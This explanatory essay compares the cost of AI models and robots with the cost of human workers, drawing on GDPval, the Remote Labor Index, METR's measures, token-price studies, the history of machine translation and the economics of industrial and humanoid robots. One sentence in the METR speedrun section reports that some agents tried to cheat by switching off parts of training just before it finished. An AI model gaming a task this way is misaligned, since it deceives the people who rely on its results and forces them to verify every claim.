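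The researchers calculated this effect at 10 meters a second. In each stride, switching the thigh from swinging backward to swinging forward takes about 250 newton-meters of torque, 2.5 times what the hip motor can produce. The motion of the rest of the robot supplies much of the difference. The effect grows with speed, so a robot with well-chosen leg weights can run faster than its motors alone would allow. The researchers therefore chose the hardware and the running motion together instead of designing the body first.

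Tao and colleagues compare BP2 with mammals by using a formula fitted to the top speeds of 171 species:

v = 25.5·m^0.26·(1 − e^(−22·m^(−0.6)))

where m is mass in kilograms and v is speed in kilometers an hour. For 36 kilograms, it gives about 60 kilometers an hour, or 16.6 meters a second. BP2's outdoor record is 65 percent of that, and its treadmill speed is 80 percent. The gap has become fairly small for running in a straight line on a hard surface, but these tests did not measure how BP2 copes with mud, rubble or a missing leg. Several of the researchers also work for Mirrorme, a robotics company in Shanghai, and they reported the record themselves.

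Better software has also made existing robots faster. Tao and colleagues describe how another group adjusted a simulation of Spot until it matched the real robot, then used it to train a controller. The controller raised Spot's top speed from 3.8 to 5.2 meters a second.

Engineers can arrive at some of nature's solutions without copying them. In *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running*, Crowley, Dao and colleagues (2025) searched for efficient gaits for the two-legged robot Cassie at different running speeds. Cassie's legs have a different shape from a person's, but its most efficient gaits were very similar to human running. Using this method, Cassie set a Guinness World Record in 2022 for the fastest 100 meters by a two-legged robot, with a time of 24.73 seconds. The human record is 9.58 seconds.

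### Moravec's paradox

Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

He explained this by how long each skill has been evolving. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. Seeing and walking feel easier to us than algebra because our brains have far more elaborate machinery for them. On this view, organisms do some work easily because the machinery for it has already evolved, and engineers who want a machine to do the same work have to repeat that development.

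The paradox is a tendency with many exceptions. Reading a printed number is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's stock prices is hard for both. Some of the original examples, such as recognizing objects in photographs, are no longer hard for machines.

Legged movement has become a weaker example too. Tao and colleagues report that Raibo2, another four-legged robot, has completed a marathon, and that robots trained by trial and error can run obstacle courses. Much of this training happens in simulation, where a program can get years of simulated practice in a few days and fall without breaking anything. Training in simulation works less well when a robot hits or touches things, because simulators model contact less accurately than most other parts of movement.

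That is a bigger problem for hands than for feet, because a foot mostly has to push against the ground, while a hand has to deal with cloth, liquids, lids and fragile things, often by touch.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition that Stanford researchers ran in 2025, measured how well programs could control a simulated two-armed robot on wheels in 50 household tasks, such as tidying rooms and preparing food. Contestants received 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people who controlled the robot remotely. The winning program scored 26 percent, including partial credit for tasks it did not finish. People had completed the same tasks with the same simulated body, so poor control limited the score, not the robot's arms and hands.

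Robots do much better when they practice a few tasks for a long time. In November 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π*0.6 model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours in a day, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. The model had learned from demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, this extra practice more than doubled successes per hour and cut the failure rate by about half. The company chose the tasks and reported its own results, which are stronger evidence that robots can become reliable at practiced work than that they can take on unfamiliar work.

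Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and the robot has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole job only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). To succeed 90 percent of the time, it needs about 99.5 percent on each step, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. Mistakes are also harder to fix in physical work than in writing, since sweeping up and replacing a broken glass takes more effort than deleting a bad paragraph.

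Training data is a further expense. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable record exists of what hands feel and do, so someone has to produce one. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations took about 1,200 hours, which would cost $48,000 in wages at $40 an hour. At the same rate, recording 16,000 hours, about as long as a four-year-old has been awake, would cost roughly $640,000. A million hours would cost $40 million, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run, although robots and their repairs would be extra.

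Nobody knows how many hours of demonstrations a general-purpose robot would need. If a million were enough, the expense would be small for a large company, and every robot of the same design could use the result. A robot with different hands might need some of the demonstrations again, so a manufacturer that keeps changing its hardware would have to keep paying for data.

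## Trials in which people and AI systems do the same tasks

Robots still need new training data for most physical work, but AI models can attempt much of the work people do at a computer. Researchers can therefore give the same task to a person and a model and compare the costs. These trials provide realistic values for most terms in the formula for cost per accepted result.

### Professional tasks

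OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest of these trials. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file.

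The researchers compared costs on 220 of the tasks. Experienced professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Other professionals in the same occupation ranked the results without being told which came from a model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the trial, did at least as well as the professional 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons. The graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

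GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the professionals and 90 times faster, at about 76 cents and four and a half minutes per task. The cost includes only what OpenAI charges to run the model. A buyer saves this much only by using all of the model's output without reading it.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore added the cost of a professional's review, which took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. They considered two ways of working. In one, the professional tries the model once and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. In the other, the professional keeps trying the model until it succeeds. Converting their ratios into dollars gives the following costs per task, compared with $361 for the professional alone:

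| Model | Win rate | Fee per attempt | Try once, then do it by hand | Try until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

When the cost of review is included, the professional costs 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as GPT-5. GPT-4o costs more than the professional, although its fee is only seven cents.

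### GPT-5 in the cost formula

The last column follows from the formula C = F/N + (r + v)/p. For GPT-5, the running cost r is $0.76, the checking cost v is $86 and the success rate p is 0.39:

(0.76 + 86)/0.39 = $222

The buyer doesn't pay separately for training, because OpenAI has to recover that cost through its fees. F is what the buyer spends on setting up the system. If setup costs $20,000 and the system produces 1,000 accepted results, F adds $20 to the cost of each result.

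Nearly all of the $222 cost of an accepted result pays for checking. If GPT-5 were free, the cost would still be about $221, whereas halving the review time would cut it to $112. Cheaper chips or tokens would therefore hardly lower the cost, but a better model would, because fewer of its results would be reviewed and then rejected.

The $222 figure also depends on attempts being independent. If GPT-5 failed every retry of a task it had failed once, the lowest cost would be the $307 for trying once. The true cost probably lies between the two, although Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional can improve the odds by changing the prompt after a failure.

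Trying the model once saves money whenever

r + v < p × H

where H is the cost of having a person do the task. An attempt with GPT-5 and a review cost $87 and save an average of 0.39 × $361, or $141. With GPT-4o they cost $86 and save $45.

The calculation may overstate the cost of using GPT-5, because it counts a result as a failure unless graders preferred it to an expert's, and buyers often accept less. When other professionals re-examined a sample of the results that had lost, they rated only about 29 percent as bad or worse, and the rest as usable or even better than the expert's version. By that standard, at least 82 percent of GPT-5's results were good enough, and each would cost about $105. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing the professional's work. An employer who spends $86 on checking it pays $447 in total.

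Rare catastrophic mistakes reduce the saving from using GPT-5. The professionals rated about 3 percent of its losing results, or nearly 2 percent of everything it produced, as catastrophic, meaning dangerous or seriously harmful if someone used them. If reviewers miss one in ten of these, about one accepted result in 450 is catastrophic. At a cost of $105 per usable result, the saving over a professional disappears if each missed mistake costs more than about $115,000. People make catastrophic mistakes too, but the trial did not measure how often.

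### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses longer jobs that clients had paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. The news site The Decoder reports that they came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the work took more than 6,000 hours. An average project therefore took at least 25 hours and cost $600, or at most $24 an hour.

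A model succeeds if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3 percent.

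The researchers limited spending to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. They chose limits that most projects would not reach, and they did not publish average spending. If the projects that Fable 5 completes are worth the average amount, trying it first saves 0.158 × $600, or $95, in freelancers' fees per project. The client saves money only if an attempt and a check together cost less than that. The same calculation gives $50 for Opus 4.8 and $38 for GPT-5.5. If every attempt reached its spending limit, none of the three would save money.

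Checking work is hard to make cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it passed the same overall share of four earlier models' projects as human evaluators did. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. One project required GPT-5.5 to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A client would have to open the 3D model in the right software to notice.

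The two trials differ on whether long tasks are harder for models. In GDPval, models' win rates were highest on tasks that took people less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the freelance projects, models were no less successful at work that took people longer, and may have been slightly more successful. Models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A model's cost advantage therefore can't be predicted from the length of a job alone.

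### What an agent costs per hour

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes 50% of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR tries to find the best an agent can do, so it often runs agents for longer than a paying customer would. Time horizons can therefore keep growing even if the agents' work becomes less affordable.

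In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart that shows how the time horizons of several agents grew with spending. He divided the cost of an attempt by the hours a person would need for the same task. This gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a software engineer's wage, which he took to be $120 an hour.

At their cheapest, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour as its gains leveled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's pay.

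Failures raise these prices. An attempt by GPT-5 at a two-hour task costs $240, the same as the engineer's, but half the attempts fail, so each success costs $480 before anyone checks it. For a 45-minute task, GPT-5 costs about $10 per attempt and $20 per success, while the engineer charges $90.

Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially. If so, useful agents will arrive later than METR's trend suggests, because buyers will have to wait for prices to fall. But he had only a few models, all now more than a year old. METR had also estimated some of OpenAI's prices, and Ord thought the true prices might be several times lower.

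### How much money an agent can use well

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that deals with cost directly, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget above which people produce more improvement for the money than an AI agent does.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods suggested that people needed about 16 hours to make training 1 percent faster. At $150 an hour, that costs about $2,500, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. Most of the time went into ideas that failed.

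The agents started from a version that people had already improved 78 times. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on fees and computing. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Some agents tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished, so someone had to verify their results.

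A newer model has done much better on other research tasks. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing and running experiments. It counts model fees, computing at $2.50 per chip-hour, and people's time at $119 an hour. On the four tasks for which the researchers plotted total spending, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the people and cost less. People did not become better value at any budget the researchers tried, so the model had no expenditure horizon within that range.

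The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't show how much of the change came from better models. Savings were also unusually hard to find in the speedrun, because volunteers had been looking for them for almost two years. The experts in *TasteVal* varied widely in performance, so the human side of that comparison is less certain. Still, the *TasteVal* result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people become cheaper than agents as soon as the work is difficult.

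### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

Developers usually price models per token, but a buyer wants finished tasks. Leaving out checking, the cost of a success is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens on a routine problem and solves it 80 percent of the time. Each correct answer costs 2.5 cents on average. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens and solves the same problem 95 percent of the time with the same number of tokens, so a correct answer costs less than half a cent. A user then gives the newer model a problem that the older one could never solve. The newer model uses 500,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, so a correct answer costs $4. Tokens now cost a fifth as much, but a correct answer costs 160 times as much as it did with the older model because the user has moved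 on to harder work.

Agents that work in many steps use tokens especially fast, because the model usually rereads the record of its earlier steps before taking the next one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens over a 100-step job and about 20 million over a 200-step job. Developers charge roughly a tenth as much for text that the model has recently read, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

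In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined archived prices with the number of tokens that models used on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The estimate of the price fall for software engineering rests on only 13 price records and is consistent with no fall.

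The researchers attribute the largest part of the fall, about a factor of three a year, to better algorithms. But some of the improvement in top scores came from spending more. On the science test, scores rose about half as fast when they held the cost of a run constant.

On a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-1, the cost of using AI fell from about 600 times the cost of paying a person to about a tenth of it in little more than a year. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 in its most expensive setting in December 2024. It solved about 88 percent of the puzzles. François Chollet, who designed the test, wrote at the time that he could pay people roughly $5 per puzzle. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, has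 since verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents per puzzle.

This is an extreme case, because o3 was at the limit of what any model could do and developers had a well-known target to aim for. Epoch AI found that the token price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices on the science test fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. New abilities tend to be overpriced, so their prices have more room to fall than those of abilities that are already cheap.

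Price indexes for the whole market show a slower fall. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched about 21,000 list prices with a measure of ability based on test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of ability fell about 40 percent a year, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 59 percent. It fell because developers sold better models at prices close to those of the old ones, while the price of any particular model hardly changed.

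Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen. For three different periods in 2025 and 2026, he estimated a rise of 36 percent a year, a rise of 120 percent and a fall of 38 percent, all compatible with no change. In November 2026 he withdrew an August result on the subject because his data did not support it.

Zhu explains that the data record token use at only one time, July or August 2026, and that he had to apply it to all the earlier months, so they can't show whether a model began to use more or fewer tokens. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI identified as the cheapest way to reach some level of performance. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of reaching a given level has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but Zhu's figures can't be used to test that estimate. Even his per-token result depends on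 list prices, which ignore discounts, and about half of the fall he found happened in two months.

These results are compatible because they describe different buyers. Someone who wants the same task done every year and switches to the cheapest adequate model has seen prices fall steeply, while someone who always buys the best model and gives it the hardest work it can do may pay more each year. The first buyer's experience is more relevant to the cost argument, which is mainly about whether a fixed set of human abilities will become affordable.

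### Emissions from writing and drawing

Comparisons of energy and emissions need the same care about what to count. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) estimates the emissions from a page of text and from an illustration. According to Donald Patterson, one of the researchers, AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page and 310 to 2,900 times less per image.

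The researchers estimated the emissions from human writing without having anyone write pages for the comparison. They assumed that a person takes about 0.8 hours to write a 250-word page, and counted the person's average emissions over that time. For an American who emits 15 tons a year, this comes to 1.7 kilograms an hour, or about 1,400 grams per page.

Most of the person's emissions continue even if a machine writes the page, an objection that also applied to Altman's comparison of energy use. A 50-watt laptop that runs for 0.8 hours causes about 16 grams of emissions at a typical American rate of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. If we count only the laptop's emissions for the person, the machine's advantage falls from 1,500 times to about 17 times.

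Counting the person's whole footprint toward the task also raises the emissions from human review. At 1.7 kilograms an hour, five minutes of reading and correcting the machine's page adds about 140 grams, over 100 times what the machine emits in the most favorable case. Including this review reduces the machine's advantage from 1,500 times to about 10. Review accounts for most of the emissions from the machine's work, just as the $86 reviews account for most of its cost in GDPval.

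Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023) that AI looks good next to a human collaborator, but "if you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck." The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Using AI may reduce emissions if the user would have hired a writer, but it increases them if the user would have written a two-line email without help. VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* reports that the paper set off a debate among researchers about how to account for such interactions between technology and society.

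The choice of model also makes a large difference. Shaolei Ren, Tomlinson and others estimated in "Reconciling the Contrasting Narratives on the Environmental Impact of Large Language Models" (2024) that an American's work had 40 to 150 times the environmental impact of the same output from Llama-3-70B. For Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, the ratio was 1,200 to 4,400. These comparisons count pages produced and leave out failed attempts and differences in quality, but a small model saves little if its pages aren't good enough to use.

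### What a well-specified task leaves out

A GDPval task begins after someone has decided what needs doing, found the files and written clear instructions, which can be much of the work in an office. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. An experienced colleague might need only a sentence of instruction, but if a manager needs an extra hour to write full instructions for the model, at about $54 an hour, the cost of an accepted result rises from $222 to $276.

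The trial also excluded tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, specialized company software or conversations with other people. METR's tasks have similar limits. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an agent with a new hire or an outside contractor who knows little about the business. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, which makes it harder to estimate the cost of replacing a job from these prices.

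Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly expect higher scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go with greater usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a machine could take over a whole profession. In a job, a worker has to choose among many interdependent tasks, notice when circumstances change and deal with the consequences of earlier mistakes, and none of these trials measured the cost of doing so.

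The trials provide good evidence of breadth. GPT-5 attempted work from all 44 occupations, and Fable 5 attempted 23 kinds of freelance work, without being rebuilt for each. A special-purpose machine could not have attempted either set of tasks. But the tasks came from established occupations, and the models learned from the large amount people have written about them. The trials therefore measure how cheaply a model can do many familiar kinds of work, and provide much less evidence about what it would cost to do a kind of work that is new to it.

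## What employers have found cheaper in practice

A trial ends when someone judges the work, but an employer also pays to fit a machine into existing work, repair it, own it while it stands idle and deal with mistakes that nobody caught in time. Machine translation has one of the longest records of these costs because the US government compared them with the cost of human translators in the 1960s.

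### The case against machine translation in 1966

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding machine translation research. The agencies had spent about $20 million on it in ten years, more than the government spent on translation in a year. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had produced a useful translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely to soon.

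The US Air Force was already using a machine that turned about 100,000 Russian words a day into rough English, which people then corrected. This correction is called post-editing. The committee compared its cost with that of the alternatives:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Machine with post-editing | $36 |
| Contract translators | $33 |
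| Joint Publications Research Service | $22 |
| Machine without post-editing | $8 |

The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office, sent work to specialists who translated part-time at home. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, which is about $22 per 1,000 Russian words because the English version is longer.

Most of the $36 paid for people's work. According to the National Academies' *Machine Translation at the Foreign Technology Division, U.S. Air Force Systems Command*, an appendix to the report, post-editing took 31 percent of the money, and assembling the final pages, with their figures and equations, took 40 percent. The computer accounted for only $3.21. If it had been free, the Air Force would still have paid about $33, the same as it paid contractors and far more than the research service charged. The $36 left out overhead and the price of the equipment.

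The machine process was also slow, taking an average of 109 days per document from start to finish, while the research service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Experts who compared the texts preferred the research service's.

Uncorrected output looked cheap at $8, but it shifted costs to the readers. Another appendix, National Academies' *Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation*, expressed this as a formula. With its figures, the saving per 1,000 words from using raw output instead of the research service was

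saving = $21.60 − $7.63 − $0.80 × number of readers

The 80 cents is the value of the extra time each reader needed, at $10 an hour. The machine was cheaper for up to 17 readers and more expensive for 18 or more. The committee had heard that one agency usually made 175 copies of a translation. If each copy had one reader, raw machine output cost about $126 more per 1,000 words.

This calculation is based on a test in which raw output took twice as long to read. In another test in the report, readers were only 21 percent slower. At that rate, each reader's extra time is worth about 17 cents, and the break-even point rises to 83 readers. Raw output still loses money with 175 readers, and people in the second test also understood at least a quarter less of what they read.

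Human translators were also cheap because there were more of them than the work required. The research service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee therefore saw no reason to spend heavily on mechanizing what it called a "small and already economically depressed industry". It looked more favorably on using computers to help translators. At a German military agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a list of the technical terms in each text, and translators who worked without the list took 66 percent longer on average.

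The committee quoted Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who expected fully automatic translation to become economical if it became possible at all, because computers were improving so quickly. His view contradicts the cost argument, and the committee itself did not argue that machine translation would always cost too much.

### Translation today

Yngve was right about the price. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists the standard service at $20 per million characters. A thousand Russian words have about 7,000 characters with spaces, so translating them costs about 14 cents. Raw output for the same number of words cost $7.63 in 1966. Prices have risen about tenfold since then, so that is about $76 in today's money, more than 500 times the current price. More than half of the 1966 cost was for typing the Russian text into the computer, and most text is now digital from the start.

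Post-editing machine translation has become cheaper than human translation too. In *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) collected rates from freelance translators in Belgium. Translation agencies paid these freelancers about €100 per 1,000 words for translation and roughly 40 percent less for post-editing. The fee for machine translation adds almost nothing to the post-editor's pay of about €60.

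Some of this saving may come from translators' weak bargaining position rather than from faster work. Only 21 percent of the freelancers who did post-editing for agencies were satisfied with the pay, and many complained that agencies imposed the rates. The American committee found in its own experiment that post-editing took as long as translating, but that people were willing to do it for less.

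There is now better evidence that post-editing saves time. *Uluslararası Çeviri Günü'nde yapay zeka, çeviride insan katkısını tartışmaya açtı* describes a 2026 Rutgers University study in which 27 professionals translated legal documents for American government agencies from English into Spanish. Post-editing was considerably faster than translating from scratch, and the quality was similar.

Figures from the company Translated suggest that correcting machine translation costs far less than human translation. OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* reports that, by the company's count, professional editors needed about 3.5 seconds per word to correct machine output in 2015 and need about 2 seconds now. At $40 an hour, 2 seconds per word comes to $22 per 1,000 words. At the same wage, a translator who produces 2,000 words in an eight-hour day, which Mondaq's *How AI Is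 Changing The Economics Of Translation* describes as still typical, costs $160 per 1,000 words. Translated sells machine translation and chose what to measure, however, and its editing time may leave out the research and final checks that a translator's day includes.

Most machine translation now has no human editor. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* reports that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month. At 2,000 words a day each, that would take about 23 million full-time translators. Nobody would have paid people to translate most of those words, so the figure is a better measure of how much people will use a nearly free service than of how many translators it has replaced.

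### Where people still pay translators

Customers keep paying translators where a mistake would cost more than the translation. Law was the most common specialty in Girletti and Lefer's survey. Realtid describes an English version of a French legal document in which the plaintiff had become "the requester". In a medical text, AI had changed the Greek letter for micro to milli, which made a dose a thousand times too high. The specialist who found this said such errors have become harder to spot because the surrounding text now reads so naturally.

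The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. It reports in The Signpost, Wikipedia's newspaper, that 119 articles took 1,068 hours of human work, or about nine hours each. The translators changed 27 percent of the AI's text before publication. Three quarters of their corrections fixed mistakes the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6 percent of the errors changed the meaning.

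At $40 an hour, nine hours of checking cost $360 per article. The association pays far less. Its stipend is a little under $400 for 20 to 40 hours of work a week, according to Data Phoenix's *AI translations are flooding Wikipedia articles with errors and hallucinations*. If that is a monthly payment, the checking costs between about $20 and $40 per article. But 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia's volunteers, whom the association does not pay, found errors in some of the published translations. The volunteers were therefore doing part of the checking, much as the readers of 1966 spent their own time on raw output.

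Professionals rarely use machine translations without checking them. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that 90 to 98 percent of survey respondents who used machine translation or language models did some post-editing. Even so, in a survey by the Swedish union DIK, 36 percent of translators said AI had made it harder to get assignments, and 46 percent said it was pushing down pay.

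### The first industrial robot

Factories had found a different way to make machines profitable. In 1961 General Motors installed a robot arm called the Unimate at a plant in New Jersey. Assembly Magazine reports that it cost $25,000, weighed 4,000 pounds and took about an hour to program. The arm took red-hot door handles and other metal parts from a die-casting machine and dropped them into cooling liquid. People farther down the line still trimmed and polished the parts by hand.

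Whether such a robot paid depended on how many hours it worked. Suppose that it replaced one worker per shift, that the worker cost $3.50 an hour with benefits, and that power and repairs cost 60 cents an hour. These are rough assumptions for the early 1960s. The last column adds another $25,000 for grippers, guards and installation:

| Shifts a day | Hours a year | Yearly saving | Payback, robot only | Payback with installation |
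|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,000 | $5,800 | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Two | 4,000 | $11,600 | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| Three | 6,000 | $17,400 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

If the robot lasted eight years on two shifts, it cost $2.16 an hour including installation, compared with $3.50 for the worker. On one shift, it cost about $3.73 an hour, so it would have worn out before it paid for itself.

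The Unimate couldn't see and always went to the same positions, so it could pick up a part only if the part was always in the same place. A die-casting machine delivers each part to the same place without extra equipment. Elsewhere, manufacturers build fixtures, frames that hold every part in the same position. If a fixture costs $5,000 and the robot handles 120 parts an hour on two shifts, the fixture adds about a cent to the cost of each part in the first year. If a workshop needs only 500 of the same part, the fixture adds $10 to the cost of each.

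This is why early robots did work that was repetitive as well as hot, heavy or dangerous. Assembly Magazine describes the Versatran, a competitor of the Unimate, that could move 20-pound parts 1,200 times an hour, or 12 tons an hour. General Motors soon used the Unimate for spot welding, where each car body stops in a known position and needs welds in the same places. According to Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2022), the company could build 110 cars an hour by 1969 with the robots' help, which people at the time claimed was twice the rate of any other car factory.

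The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million robots of this kind in the world's factories at the end of 2024. Most still depend on prepared surroundings, which supports Langlois's case for changing the environment instead of building a machine that can adapt to it. A Unimate could be taught a new job in an hour, but only if someone had already arranged the job to suit it.

### What humanoid robots cost

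Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid that preparation by building machines that fit into places designed for people. Some list prices are already low. The Chinese company Unitree introduced its G1, which is about 1.3 meters tall, at $16,000 in 2024, and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. These prices are for a robot that can move, and are a poor guide to how much work it will do.

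Most data on actual work come from the companies. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. A full-time employee works more hours than that in a year, and the fixtures and repetition would have made the job easier for an ordinary robot too. In April 2025, Fortune reported, after asking BMW, that only one of Figure's robots was working at a time.

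Agility Robotics has had paying customers for longer. Its Digit robots began moving plastic bins in June 2024 at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility said they had moved more than 100,000 bins by November 2025. That is roughly 300 per working day, which a person moving two a minute could do in two and a half hours. The contract shows that GXO was willing to pay, but neither company has published enough to work out the cost per bin.

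When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch, a person controlled it remotely for every task she saw, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

An hourly cost therefore has to include speed and supervision. Suppose that a humanoid costs $100,000 with installation, lasts three years and works 4,000 hours a year. The purchase then comes to $8.33 an hour. Repairs at $10,000 a year add $2.50, and half a kilowatt of electricity adds about 8 cents, for a total of $10.91. The rest depends on how many robots one supervisor, who earns $40 an hour, can look after. The last two columns give the cost of as much work as a person does in an hour:

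| Robots per supervisor | Cost per robot-hour | At half a person's speed | At 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.91 | $102 | $170 |
| 4 | $20.91 | $42 | $70 |
| 20 | $12.91 | $26 | $43 |

If a warehouse worker costs $30 an hour with benefits, the only cheaper robot is the one that works at half a person's speed with one supervisor for every 20 robots. A lower list price would help less than it seems. A half-speed robot with one supervisor for every four robots would still cost about $25 for each hour of human work it replaced, even if it were free to buy and install. With purchase and installation included, the cost is $42, and it would rise to about $107 if the robot worked only 1,000 hours a year.

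### Which vision tasks are worth automating

Software can face the same problem as a fixture, because someone has to pay for it before it does any work. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined this for computer vision, which lets programs interpret images. They used a US government database of occupational tasks to find those that computer vision could technically do. They asked people who knew the tasks how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of building and running one that accurate. They counted a task as worth automating only if the system cost less than the wages it would save.

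Only 23 percent of what American employers outside farming pay in wages for vision tasks goes to tasks that passed this test. Vision tasks account for about 1.6 percent of all wages these employers pay, so the tasks worth automating account for about 0.4 percent.

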